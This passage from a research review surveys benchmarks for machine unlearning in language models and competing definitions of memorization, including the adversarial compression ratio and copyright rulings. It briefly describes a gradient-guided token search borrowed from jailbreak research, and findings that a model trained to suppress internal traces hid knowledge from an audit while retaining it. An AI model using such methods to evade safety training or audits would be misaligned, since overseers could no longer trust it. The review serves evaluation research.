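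### Four simple methods and how they failed

Maini and colleagues tried four baselines. The model's average loss on the forget set is $L_F$, and its loss on the retain set is $L_R$, where loss is the prediction error that training normally reduces.

- *Gradient ascent* runs training backwards on the forget set, raising $L_F$ to make the original answers less likely.
- *Gradient difference* does the same while training normally on retained data, so it minimizes $-L_F + L_R$.
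- *KL minimization* also raises $L_F$, but keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to those it made before unlearning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far they drift.
- *Preference optimization* trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of 100 variants of "I don't know", and trains normally on retained data.

The work of unlearning had to stay proportional to the size of the forget set, as it would if a company received one small request about a huge model. Methods that use retained data therefore used only one retained example for each forgotten one. Every method ran for five epochs on Llama-2-7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model.

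On the 1% forget set, utility hardly changed, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. Llama-2-7B never scored above 0.01, and all the Phi-1.5 results were below 0.001. Ten epochs of unlearning on Phi-1.5 did not help either. With 40 questions, even a large gap can pass the test, so this failure is worse than it may look.

On the larger sets, some models scored well for forgetting but were useless for anything else. When asked what an invented author would do next, a Llama model after two epochs of KL minimization began its answer "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". Unlearning also damaged knowledge that the model had before it was trained on TOFU. When gradient difference removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B, answers deteriorated more on subjects closer to the forgotten authors. Answers about the retained authors deteriorated sharply, answers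 about real authors deteriorated somewhat less, and world facts stayed almost intact.

### Is it a fair test?

A model that outputs gibberish can get a high forget quality score, because a model that assigns every answer about the same low probability may produce truth ratios much like those of a retain model. Maini and colleagues point this out, and they plot forget quality against utility because such a model does badly on utility. Gibberish doesn't always score well on forgetting, though. They expected a model with random weights to do so, but it failed on all three forget sets. Some later work combines the two scores. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of utility and forget quality after a series of deletion requests. It computes forget quality over all the requests together, so that the score reflects whether facts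 deleted early have returned.

Another objection is that models learn TOFU's facts only in fine-tuning, whereas most real requests would concern pretraining data. This was a deliberate choice, because it makes the retain model practical to train, and even severe critics of unlearning benchmarks recommend the same arrangement for that reason. However, it means that success on TOFU is only limited evidence that a method can remove something a model learned in pretraining.

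TOFU's questions are also narrow, because they are all about authors' lives and books. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark, *LUME*, from 393 machine-written short stories, 405 invented biographies with details such as fake Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. They tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and the newer negative preference optimization (NPO), which also makes the original answers less likely but is more stable than gradient ascent. None removed the chosen material without seriously damaging the rest, so TOFU's main finding holds outside its own subject. Unlike TOFU, LUME has no measure that compares the unlearned model with a retain model, so it is harder to say how much forgetting would be right.

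The most damaging criticism came from elsewhere in Carnegie Mellon, in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A retain model makes up an answer to the first and answers the second correctly. A model unlearned with preference optimization tended to refuse the whole prompt, although it answered questions about the retained author well when they were asked alone. ECO, a newer method that uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, also did much worse on the paired prompts, and in one example it answered both questions correctly, including the one it was supposed to block. Gradient ascent's performance changed less, but it was lower to begin with.

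Thaker and colleagues also wrote a filter that replaces the output with a refusal whenever a forgotten author's name appears in the question or the answer. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget-set questions and none of the others, without changing the model. CNIL would accept this kind of blacklist only as a last resort. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't really solve TOFU, because a retain model would make up an answer instead of refusing. But *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) names papers that use TOFU's data without comparing against a retain model, and that count unlearning as successful if the model no longer produces the original answer, a test the filter would pass.

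### Testing the tests

Lipton, Kolter and Maini returned to the problem in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025), written with a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They put three benchmarks and nine unlearning methods into one software package and tested 12 of the metrics researchers use to detect remaining knowledge.

A good metric should distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that do not. To test this, the team trained 30 models on facts about 20 TOFU authors, in various wordings and formats, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then calculated an AUC for how well each metric separated the two groups. A good metric should also remain reliable after the model is altered. In one test, the team stored unlearned models' weights at lower precision, which adds no information and so should not bring facts back. In another, they trained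 the models on the forgotten facts again for one epoch. If an unlearned model learns them faster than a retain model, which was never trained on them, the metric had failed to detect knowledge that remained in the unlearned model.

The best metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer's opening a model needs to complete the rest word for word. The truth ratio best separated the two groups of models, with an AUC of 0.95, but scored only 0.43 out of 1 in the relearning test. Both figures are for a modified truth ratio that rises with a model's knowledge, whereas TOFU's original falls. The team did not run these tests on forget quality itself.

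They also ranked eight unlearning methods on the 10% forget set, using a model with about a billion weights. The overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, utility and privacy. The privacy score measures how closely a model resembles the retain model under membership inference attacks, which are attempts to determine whether a given text was in the training data.

| Method | What it does with the forget set | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
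|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Simplified NPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | Scrambles the model's internal representations | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | Trains on the model's own predictions, with the original answer marked down | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | Teaches plausible false answers | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | TOFU's preference optimization | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | Makes the original answers less likely | 0.15 | 0.69 |
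| IdkDPO | Teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranks last when privacy is included in the score and first when it is left out. Its forgetting score was 0.97, against 0.31 for the retain model, so it forgot far more than the target, and a score without privacy rewards that excess. Last place is a little harsh, though, because the team chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, which favours settings that forget too much. They did so because a developer would not normally have a retain model to tune against. Dorna and colleagues do not claim to have found the right way to rank methods, and the rankings depend so much on the formula that SimNPO's first place should not be given much weight.

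### What newer methods have achieved

Within months of TOFU's release, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported passing the 1% forget set, with a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's own Llama-2-7B model. TOFU is still one of the most widely used benchmarks for unlearning in language models, according to *UnlearningSoup* (2026). Recent papers disagree about how hard the benchmark now is. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), most methods reach an acceptable forget quality on the 1% set. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), the paper's own method scores 0.77 and 0.92 on models with one and three billion weights, but the only competing method that passes does so with a collapsed model. Different settings may explain the disagreement.

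Papers agree more about larger deletions. On the 10% set, *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* finds that only two methods, its own and NPO, produce meaningful forgetting on the small models. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that once the forget set grew to 5%, no method it compared passed the forgetting test while keeping full utility. So the trade-off that TOFU revealed in 2024 has eased when a model has to forget a couple of authors, but it remains when the model has to forget ten or twenty.

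A better score may also be a poor guide to what the model can still produce. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a Llama model. Forget quality improved by many orders of magnitude, yet the model still reproduced original answers word for word. The p-value remained well below 0.05, so the model failed the test, but reporting only the improvement would have been misleading. The researchers then sampled answers from unlearned and retain models and measured the probability each model assigned to the other's answers. By this broader measure, many methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning.

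Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined the internal activity of the 398 unlearned models released by the OpenUnlearning team. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and kept the cases where the model did not give the name. They then translated the activity in the model's middle and later layers into words, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. Part of the name appeared there more often than in the retain model for 85% of the unlearned models, including 98% of those made with SimNPO, the winner of the 2025 ranking, and 46% of those made with NPO. The difference was statistically significant for 73% of all the unlearned models.

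When Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about some of the forgotten authors, models with more of these traces recovered facts about the other forgotten authors faster, although the traces did not predict which facts would return. Training a model to suppress the traces only hid the knowledge from the audit. The model's audit score fell, but more of the facts came back under fine-tuning.

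## When has a language model memorized a text?

After unlearning, a model may no longer state a fact even though its weights still hold traces of it. Whether the unlearning worked then depends on what counts as memorization. The definition also matters in copyright disputes. When a model recites a song, the songwriter can argue that the model contains a copy, and the developer can answer that it only learned patterns common to songs.

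Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that they hoped a court could follow. Under this test, a model has memorized a text from its training data if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model output that text exactly.

### Why earlier definitions fell short

The standard test gives a model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Researchers call a text that passes *discoverably memorized*. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that a developer can easily evade this test, because a small change that alters one word of the output is enough to make a text fail. The test also misses texts whose exact continuation is only the model's second choice. The result also depends on how long the opening is and how many tokens have to match.

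Under another definition, a text is *extractably memorized* if some prompt elicits it. But that prompt may contain the text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 3,000 newer ones. The model repeated 70.1% of the old passages exactly and 70.6% of the new ones, so success at this task is not evidence of memorization.

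*Counterfactual memorization* compares models that trained on a text with models that did not. For a text $y$, it is

$$\text{mem}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{D \ni y}\,[S(A(D), y)] - \mathbb{E}_{D' \not\ni y}\,[S(A(D'), y)]$$

where $A(D)$ is the model that results from training on dataset $D$, and $S$ measures how well it does on $y$. This comes closest to isolating the effect of the text, much as TOFU's retain model does for a forget set. But each average requires training many models, which nobody can afford for a large one.

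Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that a text's presence in the training set is not enough to show that a model memorized it. They draw an analogy to comedians, who steal when they tell another comedian's jokes but not when they learn from recordings of the greats. Membership in the training set is also hard to establish, because the developer may not disclose its data and membership inference attacks on large language models are unreliable.

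### The adversarial compression ratio

The *adversarial compression ratio* (ACR) of a text $y$ for a model $M$ is

$$\text{ACR}(M,y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x |x| \ \text{ such that } M(x) = y$$

The bars count tokens, and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly $y$. The model decodes greedily, always picking the most probable next token. A training text counts as memorized if its ACR exceeds a threshold, which the paper sets at 1.

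In the paper's first example, a 4-token prompt elicits the 12-token sentence "To be or not to be, that is the question", so its ACR is $12/4 = 3$. The second example is a 26-token passage. The shortest prompt the researchers found that elicits it has 45 tokens, so its ACR is $26/45 \approx 0.58$ and it does not count as memorized.

These prompts are mostly strings of unrelated words and fragments that no user would type. The search for them borrows a method from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training:

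1. Start with five random tokens.
2. Replace tokens one at a time, using the model's gradients to choose promising candidates, until the model outputs the target or the search runs out of steps.
3. After a success, start again with one token fewer. After a failure, start again with five more and a larger allowance of steps.
4. Stop when the next length to try is no longer between the longest failure and the shortest success.

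Nobody can try every possible prompt, so there may always be a shorter one than the search found. The computed ratio is thus a lower bound on the true ACR, and a low score is weak evidence that a text is absent from the weights. When the researchers replaced the gradient-guided search with random search, using the same model and texts, the share of famous quotes counted as memorized fell from 48% to 35%, and the share of Wikipedia sentences fell from 8% to zero.

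### What the ratio detects

The researchers checked the definition on Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights and public training data. They compared texts it had probably seen many times, texts it had seen less often, and texts it could not have seen.

| Text | Average ACR | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotes | 1.17 | 48% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press news from November 2023, after training | 0.40 | 0% |
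| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

Larger models memorized more. The share of famous quotes with a ratio above 1 was 15% for the Pythia model with 410 million weights, 47% at 1.4 billion (the paper gives both 47% and 48%), 55% at 6.9 billion and 56% at 12 billion. The average ratio rose from 1.36 to 1.56 between the two largest models, although the share barely changed.

The team also had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotes. Only 11% of the paraphrases counted as memorized, which they take as a sign that ACR measures exact wording. But ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases after Pythia's training data was collected, so unless some of them happened to match existing text, a sentence that closely resembles a memorized one can also pass the test.

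Unlearning looked less effective when measured by ACR than by completion. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of the data. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but a considerable share of them remained compressible. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned only on the other 95%, so some of those answers might have been compressible anyway.

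They also examined a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. It still answered questions about the books correctly in Russian and still assigned higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones. Adversarial prompts elicited 57% of the correct answers from the original model and 50% from the modified one, a small drop. The paper also gives these percentages as the shares of Harry Potter text that were compressible, so it is unclear which the researchers measured.

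Instructing Llama-2-7B-chat to withhold famous quotes left the ACR of the quote they tested nearly unchanged.

### Does a short prompt prove memorization?

A chat model can answer "count from 1 to 1000" with thousands of tokens, which gives a very high ratio even if the whole sequence was never in its training data. Schwarzschild's own summary of the work, *Rethinking LLM memorization* (2024), places such prompts in a grey area outside the paper's scope because ACR is meant for creative works. The threshold can also be adjusted, for example by requiring a higher ratio than an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts then count as memorized. That would raise the threshold for repetitive text, but an ordinary compressor has no built-in arithmetic or stock phrases.

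Token counts are also a poor measure of information. A prompt can use any token in the vocabulary, and a free choice among 50,000 tokens carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. Tokens in prose are much more predictable, so they carry less information. If each carries about 4 bits, the line from *Hamlet* contains roughly 48 bits, while a 4-token prompt can contain up to 62. The prompt could then hold more information than the text, even with an ACR of 3.

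The same arithmetic applies to the controls. There are about 50,000 times as many strings of 17 tokens as there are shorter prompts, and each prompt leads to only one output. So in any model, at most about one random string in 50,000 can have an ACR above 1, and the zero for random tokens was almost guaranteed. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary prose. At 4 bits per token, there are about $2^{104}$ plausible passages of 26 tokens and $2^{109}$ possible prompts of 7 tokens, so every plausible passage could have its own short prompt. Only experiments can show whether a search will find those prompts, so the news articles are the control that matters.

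Schwarzschild and colleagues prefer token counts to probabilities because people without technical training can understand token counts, and because a developer can change a model's probabilities without changing its greedy output. They accept that a measure based on probabilities might seem more natural. They also found no text from outside the training data that compressed, and conclude that the method is robust against false positives.

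Cooper and colleagues have since found an apparent counterexample. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have seen because it was released in 2023. The search found a 22-token prompt that made the model produce the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model could have seen, had a ratio of only 1.21.

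The result exceeds the threshold by only one token, and the prompt reused several words from the quote, which the definition allows. Cooper and colleagues also relaxed the condition for success. The model had to give the target's tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of at least 0.9, but it did not have to output the text under greedy decoding. A prompt that only just met this condition would produce all 23 tokens in about 9% of random samples, since $0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$. The result is therefore not strictly a counterexample to the 2024 definition, but it does show that a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of memorization.

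Cooper and colleagues relaxed the condition because of a problem in the released code. In 11 of their 16 runs, the code marked prompts as successful, but the model did not reproduce the text when it generated from them. The code checks each token while giving the model the correct preceding tokens, and tiny numerical differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. This error would make ratios too high, but Cooper and colleagues do not claim that it affected the published figures.

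Their remedy is to run every test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.5% of training passages for 10 tokens, but it also did so for about 1.8% of newer passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore no more than predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. If $N$ unseen texts serve as controls, the p-value for a suspect text is

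$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

This would also work for ACR, replacing the fixed threshold of 1 with a threshold that depends on the model and the kind of text. With 99 news sentences as controls, a quote that outscored them all would have $p = 0.01$. The obstacle is computing time, because a single search on a small model can take from a few minutes to about ten hours on one graphics card.

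### Cheaper and broader measures

Several members of the original team tried to reduce the computation required. In *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the string of tokens with a single *soft token*, a list of numbers that enters the model in place of a word's embedding. These numbers can vary continuously, which makes them much easier to optimize than tokens. However, one unrestricted soft token can elicit almost any text of reasonable length, whether or not the model has memorized it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Szyller and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason not to audit unlearning with soft tokens.

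Feng and colleagues therefore restrict the soft token to a weighted sum of as few ordinary token embeddings as possible. The *adversarial sparsity ratio* (ASR) is the square root of the text's length in tokens divided by the number of embeddings in the sum. For example, a 25-token text that needs 500 embeddings has an ASR of $5/500 = 0.01$. They chose the square root because it separated memorized from unmemorized texts well in practice. ASR correlates with ACR at 0.72 on the four kinds of text in the table above, but it has no natural threshold like ACR's threshold of 1.

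They also ran a comparison that the 2024 paper lacked. They wrote encyclopedia articles about TOFU's 200 invented authors and continued training a Pythia model on 180 of the articles, repeating some up to 70 times. The model's loss fell significantly even on questions about the 20 authors they left out, presumably because it had learned the style of the invented biographies. The number of embeddings needed did not change significantly for those 20 authors, but it clearly fell for articles repeated 20 times. This is good evidence that the measure responds to specific content, at least in one small model.

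Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, use compression in a different sense. They test whether the compressibility of the training text itself predicts how well a model remembers it. They gave models 100 tokens of a training text and counted the edits needed to turn the next 50 tokens of output into the real continuation. For single passages, the correlation between the number of edits and the text's entropy (a measure of how varied its tokens are) was only about 0.6. They attribute this to the small sample, since 50 tokens cover at most 0.1% of a typical vocabulary. When they pooled all passages that needed the same number of edits and calculated one entropy per group, the correlation rose above 0.9.

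That criticism applies to scores of how compressible individual texts are, not to ACR, which Huang and colleagues mention only as one of several yes-or-no definitions and did not test. Their method also cannot replace ACR, because a result for a pool of passages cannot show whether a model memorized a particular poem. The correlation was also 0.97 on test questions the model had never seen, so it is probably due largely to how predictable the text is.

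The most direct answer to the problem of units is to measure memorization in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a limit on prompt length cannot separate memorization from generalization, because a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. They compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a text $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the *unintended memorization* of the text in bits is approximately

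$$\text{mem}_U(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the tested model gives it $2^{-60}$, the tested model has memorized 40 bits of the sentence. If both models can work out a sum equally well, the tested model has memorized zero bits of it.

One experiment measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 1.4 billion weights could store about 630 megabytes.

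This account handles counting and arithmetic much better than ACR does, but it depends heavily on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a superset of the data. If that model has also memorized a famous quote, the quote scores close to zero, which would be odd in a copyright case. The score is also computed from probabilities, which gradient ascent lowers, so a low score after unlearning may mean only that the text has become harder to elicit.

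### Memorization in court

No court or regulator appears to have relied on ACR so far. Schwarzschild proposed it only as one of several pieces of evidence in a case. One advantage of ACR as evidence in copyright suits is that it gives a figure for a single text. These suits concern particular works, and Cooper points out in *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models* that the usual average rates over a whole dataset are poorly suited to such questions.

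Judges have reached different conclusions about what memorization means in law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors in California, the plaintiffs' expert argued that training compresses the expressive content of books into the model. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* calls such arguments "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". In June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had kept compressed copies but still ruled that training them was fair use. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing copies.

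In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model itself can be a copy of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. A week later, in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights are copies. The court compared the lyrics with the model's output after simple prompts, and found them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. This is close to the completion test that Schwarzschild and colleagues considered too easy to evade, but evasion was not an issue here because the model produced the lyrics.

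Whether a model stores a text or only produces it can affect the legal remedy. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, said in *AI's Memorization Crisis* (The Atlantic, 2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask for the copy to be destroyed.

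The share of a book that a model appears to have memorized can also be much larger than the share it can be expected to reproduce. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the control. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of the novel a higher probability than any comparable passage in the control. But it could be expected to reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.
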